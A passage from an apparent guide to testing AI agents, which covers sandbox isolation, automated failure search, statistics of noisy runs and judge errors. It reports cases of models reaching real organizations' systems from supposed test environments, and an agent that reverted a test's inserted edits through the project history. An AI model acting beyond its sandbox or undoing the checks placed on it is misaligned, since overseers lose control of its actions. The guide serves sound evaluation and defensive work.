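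### Verify that staging is isolated

A staging environment is safer only if the agent cannot reach real systems from it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, because of a misconfiguration, its models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations while running in test environments. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, and neither the company nor its testing partner knew this was false. Anthropic concludes that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

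Checking transcripts afterwards is less reliable. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a fourth incident, which the company found later.

Those agents had instructions to break into a system, so they were far more likely than a refund agent to look for a way out. But a refund agent doesn't need to look for one if someone has left a live payment key in its settings. It can send real money while doing exactly what the testers asked. Before each experiment, the airline should therefore:

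1. Remove every live password and payment key from the staging machines, and confirm that the test keys do not work on the live payment account.
2. Block all outgoing connections except those on a written list. The list will rarely be empty, because the model itself usually runs on another company's servers.
3. Try to reach the live booking system, the live payment account, the mail server and an ordinary website from inside the agent's own environment, using the same tools and permissions as the agent. Every attempt should fail.
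4. Replace customer records with invented ones whose email addresses and phone numbers belong to the airline.
5. Monitor outgoing traffic from outside the agent's environment, and make an unlisted connection stop the run automatically. A harmless attempt to connect to an unlisted address shows whether this works.

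## Searching automatically for conditions that make an agent fail

A chaos experiment tests a failure that someone has already thought of. To find failures no one has thought of, a tester can have software try many combinations of settings, such as the number of flights on offer and the wording of Ana's message, and focus on the combinations where the agent does badly.

Such a search shows where an agent fails. To estimate how often it fails on a given kind of variant, a tester can draw variants of that kind at random and measure the share on which the agent fails. The share of failed runs in a search does not estimate this rate, because the search keeps returning to settings that have already caused trouble. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) likewise treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability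 of failure as separate tasks.

In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested several assistants for cars, including one that controls lights, windows and heating. With GPT-5 as the model, two hours of guided search found an average of 133 failures, compared with 40 for two hours of random testing. The assistant was the same in both cases, so the higher count reflects the search method.

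### A small grid of settings

The tester first lists the settings that the software may change. For Ana's task, the list might be:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Thursday-morning flights on offer | 2, 10 or 40 |
| Position of the cheapest flight in the results | First or last |
| Name of the date field | `dep_date` or `departure_day` |
| First flight search | Works or times out |
| Ana's message | Short, or with a story about her holiday |

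This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. The extra flights all cost more than $180, so the correct outcome never changes. A tester could run all 48, but the number of combinations grows quickly as settings and values are added. Sorokin and colleagues calculate that eight settings with five values each give over 390,000 combinations, which would take more than 20 days at five seconds per test.

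Suppose the agent fails in 60% of runs when there are 40 flights and the cheapest is last, in 20% when there are 10 flights and the cheapest is last, and in 5% otherwise. The tester doesn't know this yet. The overall failure rate depends on how often each combination s occurs:

failure rate = Σ (share of requests with s) × (chance of failure under s)

If all 48 combinations are equally common, the failure rate is about 17%. If only 2% of the airline's real customers encounter the worst condition and 10% encounter the second worst, it is 7.6%. A search that has settled on the worst condition will have a hit rate near 60%. To calculate the 7.6% from the search results, the airline would also need its own records of how often each condition occurs.

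### Scoring and proposing candidates

A graded score can guide the search better than an ordinary pass-or-fail check because it shows which passing settings came closer to failure. In Ana's case, the score could be the amount she overpays, averaged over a few runs. When Sorokin and colleagues searched for unsafe answers, they used a model to score each answer from 0 to 1 during the search and a yes-or-no judgment for the final verdict. For car controls, part of the score compares the car's final state with the requested one and penalises changes that nobody asked for.

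A search can also exploit scoring errors. The model that judged the assistants' replies had an F1 of 0.96 against human judgments for car controls but only 0.71 for navigation, so some of the navigation replies counted as failures were probably good.

The simplest method is to draw candidates at random. An evolutionary search keeps the settings with the worst outcomes and makes new candidates by swapping values between two of them or changing a value at random. If Ana overpays by an average of $15 when there are 10 flights and the cheapest is last, the search might try 40 flights. If she then overpays by an average of $40, the search continues from that setting. A language model can also write candidates, based on a description of the agent and what is likely to confuse it.

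Guided search sometimes finds no more failures than random testing. On BMW's own version of the car-control assistant with GPT-5, random testing found about 32 failures, while two versions of the search designed to find varied failures found 31 and 29. Failure-finding methods also tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). When Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures, their original method, *STELLAR* (2026), covered an average of 72% of the groups, compared with 78% for random testing. Rewarding candidates that differed from earlier failures raised the search's coverage to 78%, but it then found fewer failures in total.

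*When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that store facts from past conversations and look them up later. Its tool, U-Fuzz, changes either the question or the stored facts, one change at a time, and checks that each change is valid before running the test. For example, it might rephrase a question, or update a fact to see whether the agent still uses the old value. U-Fuzz keeps a test for further changes if it makes the agent retrieve a stored fact that no earlier test has reached, or a new combination of facts. It records failures separately and never uses them to steer the search, so errors in the success check can't affect which tests it keeps.

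On one memory system, 8,000 runs of U-Fuzz found an average of 45 distinct failures. Random changes found 13, changes written by a language model found 22, and changes that a model predicted would cause failures found 23. U-Fuzz also found the most failures on the other three memory systems and on a second benchmark. Repeated failures of the same kind count once, so dividing 45 by 8,000 would not give a failure rate.

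### Telling agent errors from impossible settings

An agent always fails an impossible task, so a search that rewards failure will drift towards settings that make the task impossible unless they are filtered out. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, built a tool called AIProbe that filters them out. None of the agents they tested uses a language model. Most learned by trial and error in a simulator, for example to steer one aircraft away from another, and one plans a route through a maze with lava tiles.

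AIProbe chooses test conditions by Latin hypercube sampling rather than by steering towards failures. This method divides the range of each setting into equal intervals and takes values from every interval, so even a modest sample covers the full range of each setting. A separate planner then tries sequences of the agent's possible actions in the simulator. If the planner reaches the goal safely and the agent doesn't, AIProbe records an agent error. If no safe route exists, it records an environment error.

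In the lava maze, an average of 6,815 of the 10,000 generated tasks were impossible, and the standard agent solved all the others. Without the planner, a tester would have recorded a 68% failure rate for an agent that had made no mistakes.

In the game Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 tasks, and it can't handle environments with random outcomes. A tester should count a timeout as unresolved, because it doesn't show that the task is impossible. Planning by trial is also harder for language-model agents, because they can write almost anything as a tool argument. For Ana's task, however, a short script can find the cheapest Thursday-morning flight and call the booking tool. For less structured tasks, testers can use a saved solution or a solver agent like the one in *A Matter of TASTE*.

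Mehta and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write 10,000 settings in which each agent would probably fail. The standard aircraft agent failed in about 4,890 of them, compared with 483 of AIProbe's settings. The ratio is uncertain because another table in the paper lists 54 failures for the same agent under AIProbe's sampling. When several agents had to navigate together, GPT-4o's settings produced 137 failures and AIProbe's produced 139.

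The researchers conclude that GPT-4o finds more failures but samples a narrow part of the space. Their data clearly support the claim about narrow sampling in only two of the five environments. In Flappy Bird, for example, GPT-4o's settings covered 62% of the space and AIProbe's covered 99.9%. In the lava maze, GPT-4o's coverage was slightly higher than AIProbe's.

These failure counts also include impossible tasks. The standard lava agent failed in 8,793 of GPT-4o's mazes and 6,815 of AIProbe's. The agent solved every solvable maze from AIProbe, so GPT-4o's higher count may only mean that it wrote more impossible ones. A model told to make an agent fail can do so most easily by making the task impossible, so its suggestions need the strictest solvability checks.

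### Why hits need fresh runs

The worst result among many noisy ones usually looks worse than it is. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time under each of 200 settings, so that none of the settings matters. The tester runs each setting five times. The chance that a given setting fails at least three times is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

With 200 settings, the tester can expect 1.7 such results, and the chance of at least one is 82%. The tester would probably report that a setting raises the failure rate from 10% to at least 60%, but in 30 fresh runs with that setting, the agent would fail about three times.

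Selection also exaggerates real effects. In Ana's grid, eight combinations have a true failure rate of 60%. If the tester runs each of them five times, there is a 48% chance that at least one fails all five and so has an observed failure rate of 100%.

The remedy is to use the first set of runs only to choose the hits, then measure those hits with new runs. Including the original runs in the final figure would bring back part of the exaggeration. Reporting only the worst of 20 retested hits would also exaggerate, though less, so the tester should report all 20 or run the worst one again.

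Repeating a test can rule out failures that happened by chance, but not those caused by faults in the test environment. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a driving failure as valid only if it occurs in three different simulators. An airline could similarly try to reproduce a failure in a second, separately built copy of its booking system, though this would be worth doing only for serious failures.

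### Shrinking a failing case

A confirmed hit may contain settings unrelated to the failure. Suppose Ana's agent failed 18 of 30 fresh runs with 40 flights, the cheapest last, a renamed date field, a timeout and a long message. The tester restores one setting at a time to its original value and keeps the change if the agent still fails about as often.

| Change | Failures in 30 runs | Decision |
|---|---|---|
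| Restore `dep_date` | 17 | Keep |
| Let the first search work | 19 | Keep |
| Shorten the message | 18 | Keep |
| Reduce the list to 2 flights | 2 | Undo |
| Put the cheapest flight first | 1 | Undo |

The remaining case has a long list with the cheapest flight at the end. It is 1-minimal, meaning that restoring either of these settings to its original value makes the failure disappear. A different order of steps might lead to another 1-minimal case, so this may not be the only cause. The tester can then vary the length of the list. If failures jump just above 25 flights, for example, the scaffold may be showing only the first 25 results unless the agent asks for more.

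This technique, called delta debugging, originally relied on each case either always failing or never failing. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, adapted it for an elevator dispatcher and a small wheeled robot whose results varied between identical runs. Their basic method runs every shortened case 30 times and keeps it only if statistical tests show that it fails about as often as the original and that the failures have similar characteristics. The second condition matters for Ana too, because a shortened case might cause a double booking instead of making her overpay.

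Thirty runs per step take a long time. A faster version provisionally accepts a shortened case if a single run produces a similar failure. It does the 30 runs only when the single run doesn't produce a similar failure or when the search is nearly finished. If the case then proves unreliable, the software goes back to an earlier one. This version had a lower median running time in all nine test scenarios, but the difference was statistically significant in only three.

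The shortened elevator cases reproduced the failure more often than the originals. Valle and colleagues suggest that removing irrelevant events also removes sources of variation. A failure that occurs in most runs is much easier to debug than an occasional one. But shrinking selects candidates that happened to fail, so the final case needs fresh runs. Testers should also compare the failure rate at each step with that of the original failing case, not the previous step, because several small drops could add up to a large one.

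### Testing a proposed cause on new tasks

Shrinking identifies the settings necessary for a failure in one task, but the agent might make the same mistake in other tasks. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this by building new tasks around a proposed cause.

ProbeAgent starts from a benchmark task that the agent has failed once. A language model builds altered versions of the task with working environments, and the agent attempts them. When the agent fails, the model reads the record of the run and proposes an explanation, including the condition that triggered the mistake and what the agent should have done. The model then builds "sibling" tasks that keep this condition but change the subject, data or file format.

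For example, an agent might calculate a total from a spreadsheet but stop without saving the report. A sibling task could ask it to query a database and save the result in a different format. The mistake recurs only if the agent again does the work but stops without trying to save it. A wrong calculation or a failed attempt to save would be a different mistake.

Huang and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model and scaffold on tasks derived from 10 benchmarks. They collected 1,244 explained failures, some from the same run, and generated 536 descriptions of failure types. One describes agents that hand a customer over to a person and then skip the required closing steps. Two human reviewers accepted 90% of a sample of descriptions as accurate and correctly rejected 83% of similar but wrong ones.

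The 536 descriptions do not represent 536 established weaknesses. The failures fell into 565 groups, of which 361 contained only one failure, and 29 groups got no usable description. The sibling tests give a better idea of how many explanations hold up. Of 239 proposed causes, 119 reached this stage:

| Result in sibling tasks | Proposed causes |
|---|---|
| Mistake recurred in at least two-thirds | 20 |
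| Mistake recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Mistake never recurred | 48 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

Among the 94 causes with enough siblings, about half never recurred and only about a fifth met the standard for a general behaviour. A plausible explanation of one failed run is therefore weak evidence that the agent has a general problem. The explanation may be wrong, the mistake may depend on details of the original task, or the agent may have failed by chance.

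The standard for recurrence is also fairly lenient. A sibling counts if the mistake appears in any of its runs, and the search normally ran each sibling three times. An agent that makes a mistake in 30% of runs would make it at least once in about 66% of siblings. The 20 confirmed causes, which are labelled "agent behaviour", can therefore include mistakes that the agent usually avoids.

Building fair tasks was harder than finding failures. In 1,451 attempts to build a task, automatic checks rejected 349 candidates because the reference solution failed or an agent that did nothing passed. A reviewing model rejected another 638, most often because the success check rewarded a shortcut. The researchers manually checked 20 of the finished environments and found that six still had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. The same model, GPT-5.6-Sol, built the tasks, reviewed them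 and explained the failures, so it may have missed its own mistakes.

The number of failures found is also a poor way to compare agents. Claude Sonnet 5 produced 105 failures in one scaffold, Terminus 2, and between 30 and 40 in each of three others. But the search built different tasks for each scaffold, and Terminus 2 timed out in 46% of runs, compared with 12–13% for the others. For a fairer comparison, Huang and colleagues ran 15 combinations of model and scaffold on the same five environments, with only 18 runs per combination. Failure rates ranged from 22% for Kimi K3 to 94% for GPT-5.4-nano. These rates apply only to those five environments, which were chosen because they separated strong agents from weak ones.

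### Do contrived failures matter?

A search can produce conditions that no customer will encounter, such as 40 flights, a renamed field, a timeout and a holiday story all at once. Spending a week on such a case could delay repairs that would help many more people. But such a combination may contain an ordinary problem. Once shrunk, Ana's case requires only a long list with the cheapest flight at the end, which could happen on any busy route.

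Some of the failures that Sorokin and colleagues found are just as ordinary. One assistant refused a request to turn off a light and "kill the fan", apparently because it took the slang for a threat. It responded to another request by changing the windows and headlights, though the customer had mentioned neither. An expert from BMW, which had helped to develop the test, judged that all six types of failure in this assistant could realistically happen, but did not assess how often they do.

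Some hits have no visible effect on users. U-Fuzz, for instance, can record a failure when an outdated fact ranks above the current one in the agent's memory, even if the agent then answers correctly. This is a useful warning to the developer, but it shouldn't count as a wrong answer.

To decide what to fix, the airline can multiply how often the shrunken condition occurs in its logs by the confirmed failure rate and the cost of each failure. If 2% of 10,000 monthly requests involve the long list, a 60% failure rate means about 120 failures a month. Rare failures can still be worth fixing if they are expensive or the repair is simple, such as passing the full list to the agent.

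The airline can add the shrunken cases to its permanent tests and search again after major changes. It shouldn't wait for a search that finds nothing before it releases an agent, because a longer search will usually find something. It also needs a separate set of randomly drawn tasks to measure the failure rate, since an agent that passes every case found by earlier searches may have improved only on those cases.

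## Separating a perturbation's effect from run-to-run randomness

If an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs, two runs under identical conditions will give different results 32% of the time. The probability of a pass followed by a failure is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and a failure followed by a pass is equally likely.

Suppose the airline gives such an agent 100 tasks and runs each one once as written and once reworded, and the rewording has no effect. The agent will pass about 16 tasks as written and fail them when reworded. An engineer who reads those 16 transcripts could probably find something in each rewording to blame. In about 16 other tasks, the rewording will seem to have helped, so the average difference will be close to zero. But no single pair of runs is good evidence of what caused a failure.

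### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run randomness on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open models in two scaffolds, each at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. They ran all 500 tasks ten times for each of the 12 combinations, 60,000 runs in total. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

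Those ranges are wider than the usual gap between two scores because each is the difference between the highest and lowest of ten scores. The median standard deviation of a score was 1.5 points. Two single scores from the same agent would then typically differ by about 1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.1 points, and by more than 4 points about one time in twenty.

Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the standard deviation across runs, partly because rounding errors depend on how a server groups requests. A temperature of zero can also change how well the agent performs. The score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold.

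Small differences early in a run grow. In one task at temperature zero, two runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Giving the clean and perturbed runs the same random seed can't cancel the randomness either, because the runs will diverge at the first token that differs.

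The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so it is larger on smaller benchmarks. If 500 tasks give a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 50 similar tasks would give about 4.7 points and 25 would give about 6.7. Many of the robustness studies described so far used 20 to 50 tasks.

Repeating every experiment is expensive, so some researchers measure the noise once and reuse the figure. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, ran eight baseline settings three times each, on 100 or 200 tasks. The standard deviation of the success rate ranged from 0.87 to 4.00 points. When they ran a modified agent only once, they accepted a change as real if it exceeded 1.9 times the baseline's standard deviation.

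This is a sensible way to save runs, but three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. Hu and colleagues calculate that the estimate has a relative error of about 52%. Allowing for that error with a standard t-test would raise the multiplier from 1.9 to about 3.4. A tester can get a steadier estimate from the same runs by counting how often each task's result changed between repetitions, because this uses the results of 200 tasks instead of three totals.

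### Computing limits

The computing resources available to an agent can also change its score. According to learn-anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, a copy of a post that Anthropic published in February 2026, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 points between the most and least generous resource settings. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026) lists the six settings, which ranged from strict enforcement of the benchmark's listed allowance to no limit. The model, scaffold and tasks stayed the same.

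Under the strictest resource limit, 5.8% of runs hit infrastructure errors. According to a summary by ZenML, a software company, raising the limit to about three times the listed allowance mainly prevented such errors. Raising it further helped agents solve more tasks. Anthropic advises doubting leaderboard gaps below 3 points.

A 6-point difference is as large as many of the perturbation effects testers try to measure. If the airline ran its clean tasks on a quiet server and the reworded ones on a busy server, it could mistake the effect of server load for degradation caused by the rewording. The tester should give both conditions the same limits and alternate between them so that any slowdown affects both. The tester should also count timeouts separately, because a perturbation that only slows the agent can cause a failure under a tight time limit.

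The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to choose the limits for version 4.0, which allows eight hours for every task and produces fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. They now require new runs after any change to the agent's environment. Robustness testers should do the same and never compare new perturbed runs with clean runs from an older version. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that repairs to the tasks in version 2.0 raised agents' scores by up to 12 points.

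### Pairing clean and perturbed runs

To separate the perturbation's effect from chance, the tester repeats both conditions on every task. For task i, let r₀(i) be the success rate in the clean runs and r_p(i) the success rate in the perturbed runs. The degradation for that task is

Δ(i) = r₀(i) − r_p(i)

and the overall result is the average of Δ(i) over all tasks. Each task serves as its own comparison, so a hard task lowers both rates and doesn't distort the difference.

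The tester then has to decide how to divide the perturbed runs. With 20 runs for Ana's task, the airline could try 20 rewordings once each or 4 rewordings five times each. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) works out which is better.

Let p_V be the agent's chance of success on a randomly chosen variant V. Three quantities matter:

- μ, the average of p_V, which the tester wants to estimate;
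- σ², the variance of p_V, which measures how much variants differ in difficulty;
- ν, the average of p_V(1 − p_V), which measures the agent's randomness on a fixed variant.

They are linked by σ² + ν = μ(1 − μ), the total variance of a single run on a random variant.

If the tester runs one variant K times, the variance of its observed success rate is σ² + ν/K. Repetition averages out the agent's randomness but leaves the luck of having drawn an easy or hard variant. Averaging over N independent variants divides this by N. With R = N × K runs in total, the variance of the estimate is

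(σ² + ν/K) / N = (Kσ² + ν) / R

This grows with K, so for a fixed number of runs the best choice is K = 1, a new variant every time. Suppose that average success on Ana's rewordings is 0.7 and σ² = 0.04, which means that success rates on different rewordings have a standard deviation of 20 points. Then ν = 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.04 = 0.17, and 20 runs give these standard errors:

| Rewordings | Runs of each (K) | Standard error |
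|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.102 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.136 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.220 |

Twenty runs on four rewordings are worth about as much as 11 runs on 11 different ones.

The result assumes that variants cost nothing to make. If someone has to check each one by hand, it is worth running each variant more than once. When preparing a variant costs c times as much as running it once, the most economical number of runs per variant is roughly K = √(cν/σ²). With c = 4 and the numbers above, K is about four.

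Running each variant once also makes it impossible to tell whether failures come from randomness or from particular rewordings. Suppose one agent has a 70% chance of succeeding on any rewording, while another always succeeds on 70% of the rewordings and always fails on the rest. Both would pass about 70% of the runs. The airline could fix the second agent by finding the rewordings it can't handle, but it would have to run some rewordings more than once to know which agent it has.

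### Fourteen ways to rewrite code

Mahmud and colleagues applied this design to coding agents. Their study, also listed as *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, tests whether agents can still repair a project after someone rewrites its code without changing what the code does.

Nine of the 14 kinds of edit rewrite existing code, for example by swapping the two branches of a condition, renaming a local variable or splitting a piece of text in two. The other five insert code that has no effect. Two of these are decoys that repeat a word from the problem report in an unused line or method, so that an agent searching for that word finds the wrong place.

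Even simple edits can change how a large project behaves. Swapping the two sides of an addition is harmless for numbers but changes the result for text, so the software makes the swap only when it can establish that both sides are numbers. To validate the edits, Mahmud and colleagues applied each kind wherever it fitted in three Python projects and found that all of the projects' tests, about 43,000 in total, gave the same results as before.

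This check was not repeated on the finished variants, which combine three kinds of edit and often come from other projects. An unsafe edit in one of these variants would count as degradation.

The experiment covered 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set. Four models, Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each worked in two scaffolds. Mini-SWE agent gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode adds many tools and helper agents. This makes 16 configurations of model, scaffold and benchmark. For every task, each agent made 20 runs on the original code and one run on each of 20 variants. The edited files always included those that needed repair, and the edits targeted a median of about 7% of the code's lines.

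Success fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and the drop was statistically significant in 6. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. These losses are small compared with those from failed tools or missing information.

No model was the most robust in every setting. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent and 5.5 in OpenCode, while MiniMax lost 2.7 and 0.5. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus had the largest drop of the four models in one scaffold and the smallest in the other. Mahmud and colleagues call this a jagged frontier and conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and workload. The largest differences support this conclusion, but some of the changes in ranking are probably noise. They test whether each drop differs from zero but don't test whether the drops differ from one another.

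They also find the simpler scaffold, mini-SWE agent, more robust. On SWE-bench Pro, the average loss was 1.9 points in mini-SWE agent and 3.7 in OpenCode. On SWE-bench Verified, the losses were 1.3 and 1.9, a difference too small to conclude much from.

Three of the 26 tasks account for about two-thirds of Opus's average drop of 6.7 points. Opus lost 50 points on one of them, and without that task the average drop would be about 5 points. The task comes from element-web, a project written mainly in TypeScript. The editing software handles only Python, so it may never have touched the code that needed repair. Decoys in the project's Python files could have misled the agent, or conditions could have changed between the clean runs and the later perturbed runs.

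Costs rose more consistently than failures did. Among successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, the perturbed ones cost more in all eight configurations, by 4.0% to 22.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, costs rose by 8.8% to 12.6% in OpenCode and hardly changed in mini-SWE agent. Cost is a more sensitive measure because it gives a number for every run instead of a pass or a fail. However, inserted code makes files longer, so part of the increase comes from reading more text.

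Some agents noticed the edits. MiniMax once looked through the project's history, saw that the latest change had introduced the odd code, and undid that change before starting the repair. This happened often enough in early trials that Mahmud and colleagues limited the number of decoys. A tester can make such reversals rarer by keeping the edits out of the project's history.

### How many runs a test needs

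A tester should choose the number of runs before starting, based on the smallest drop worth detecting. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂, the number of independent runs needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. For a fall from 80% to 70%, n = 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290.

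| Fall in success rate | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | about 80 |
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |
| 80% to 75% | about 1,090 |
| 80% to 78% | about 6,500 |

Halving the drop to be detected roughly quadruples the required sample size. In AgentAssay, Bhardwaj uses a critical value of 1.64 instead of 1.96 because a regression test looks only for a decline. This reduces the required sample size from 290 to about 230.

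Repeating a fixed benchmark takes somewhat fewer runs, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. At the median noise level that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 full passes over SWE-bench Verified per agent, or 4,500 runs, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 passes.

### Why repeating a task says little about new tasks

The airline could reach 290 runs by repeating 10 tasks 29 times each. That would measure the effect on those 10 tasks precisely, but its customers will bring other tasks. Suppose a renamed data field makes the agent fail every time on one kind of task, which accounts for a tenth of all tasks, and has no effect on the rest. A random sample of 10 tasks has a 35% chance of including none of the affected tasks, and in that case no number of repetitions would reveal the problem. With 54 tasks, the chance falls to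 0.3%.

Mahmud and colleagues state that the confidence intervals in *A Jagged Frontier* cover only randomness between runs on the chosen tasks. The results are much less certain if those tasks are treated as a sample of similar tasks. For Opus's 6.7-point drop, the three large losses alone then imply a margin of error of at least 5 points in either direction. Even that is optimistic, because the researchers chose tasks that Opus had already solved once.

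A tester can calculate such a margin by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's clean and perturbed runs together. When the aim is to predict performance on new work, extra money is usually better spent on new tasks than on more runs of old ones.

### Stopping early and admitting doubt

A sample size fixed in advance wastes runs when the answer is clear early. But if a tester checks the results after every batch and stops as soon as they look significant, false alarms become more likely. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%.

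Sequential tests have stopping rules that allow for repeated checks. AgentAssay uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. To decide whether an agent succeeds 80% or 70% of the time, the tester keeps a running total:

```
each success adds   ln(0.70 / 0.80) = -0.134
each failure adds   ln(0.30 / 0.20) = +0.405

stop and pass the agent at  -1.56
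stop and fail the agent at  +2.77
```

These limits allow a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 20% chance of passing a bad one. Twelve successes in a row are enough to pass, and seven failures in a row to fail. By Wald's formulas, the test takes about 52 runs on average if the true success rate is 80% and 68 if it is 70%, compared with 109 for a fixed-size test.

All of these numbers are far below 290 because the test compares the agent with a fixed standard of 80%. If the 80% is an estimate from clean runs, it has its own error and the tester needs more data. The tasks should also come in random order, because several easy ones at the start could end the test too soon.

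AgentAssay (Bhardwaj) can return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate and compares it with a required minimum. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. For example, if the minimum is 85% and an agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs (90%), the interval is about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. If it succeeds in 180 of 200 runs, the success rate is still 90%, but the interval narrows to about 85.1% to 93.4%, and the agent passes.

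In a comparison between two versions, an agent fails only if the drop is statistically significant and larger than a tolerance set in advance. It passes if the drop is not significant and the test had enough runs to detect one that mattered. With a 5-point tolerance, a real 1-point drop becomes significant after enough runs, so the verdict is "inconclusive" and more data will not change it. For robustness tests, it is simpler to calculate an interval for the degradation and pass the agent if the whole interval lies below the tolerated loss.

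Bhardwaj also proposes comparing "behavioural fingerprints", which summarise the tools, steps and output in each run. He reports that this detected 86% of changes in experiments where pass-or-fail results detected none. Fingerprints are useful as an early warning, but a change in behaviour does not necessarily mean worse performance. On the rewritten SWE-bench Verified tasks, Opus took about 20% fewer steps in mini-SWE agent, but its success rate fell by only 1.8 points.

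### Testing many perturbations at once

If a tester tries 20 harmless perturbations and tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. AgentAssay uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which keeps the overall chance at 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the perturbation has no effect. With four perturbations, the calculation might look like this:

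| Perturbation | p-value | Must not exceed | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed field | 0.004 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| Search timeout | 0.015 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167 | Yes |
| Holiday story | 0.030 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 | No |
| Typos | 0.200 | Testing has stopped | No |

Without the correction, the holiday story would have counted as harmful too.

Mahmud and colleagues report no such correction for their 16 configurations. If the edits had no effect, about one configuration would show a significant change at the 5% level by chance. Six showed significant drops, which is strong evidence that the edits do some harm, though it is less certain that all six drops are real. The evidence for individual tasks is weaker still. Only 14 of the 432 combinations of task and configuration had an interval that excluded zero, and some of those were improvements.

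### Noise from model judges

When a language model grades the runs, its verdicts add further randomness. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, an Apple benchmark for agents that work with images, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the same runs three times. The standard deviation of the success rate was 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. When they repeated the agents' runs as well, the figures were 1.21 and 0.70. Repeating both the runs and the grading should produce at least as much variation as repeating the grading alone, so Kimi's lower figure is another sign that three repetitions are too few to estimate the variation precisely.

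A judge's consistent errors can matter more than its randomness. Ma and colleagues had three experts label 100 runs. The judge passed 32 of the 44 runs that a majority of the experts passed, and 2 of the 56 that the majority failed. Replacing the judge with a Qwen model raised the score of one agent, also a Qwen model, by 12.4 points. The Qwen judge graded Qwen agents more leniently than others.

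Such errors do not cancel out when a tester subtracts one success rate from another. If the first judge passed 73% of good runs and 4% of bad ones in both the clean and perturbed conditions, the measured drop would be only 69% of the real one, so a true fall of 10 points would look like about 7. The error rates could also differ between the conditions, for example if the judge marks down runs in which the agent apologizes after a tool fails.

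Checking the final state avoids the problem when a task allows it. When a task requires a judge, the tester should use the same judge model and instructions for both conditions, hide which runs are perturbed, and have people label a sample of runs from each condition.

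## Reporting robustness alongside accuracy

After grading the runs, the tester has a count of successes for each task under each condition. They can reduce these counts to a few numbers in many ways, and which one they choose can affect which of two agents looks more robust.

### Seven measures on one set of results

The table gives invented results for the airline's agent on five tasks. Each entry is the number of successes in ten runs.

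| Task | Clean | Reworded request | Renamed field | Search timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a flight | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Cancel a booking | 10 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Refund a fare | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Add a bag | 8 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Seat a family together | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Success rate | 80% | 80% | 64% | 66% |

The average over the three perturbations is 70%. Below, c is the clean success rate, p is the perturbed success rate, and C(s, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the s that succeeded out of n.

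| Measure | Formula | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
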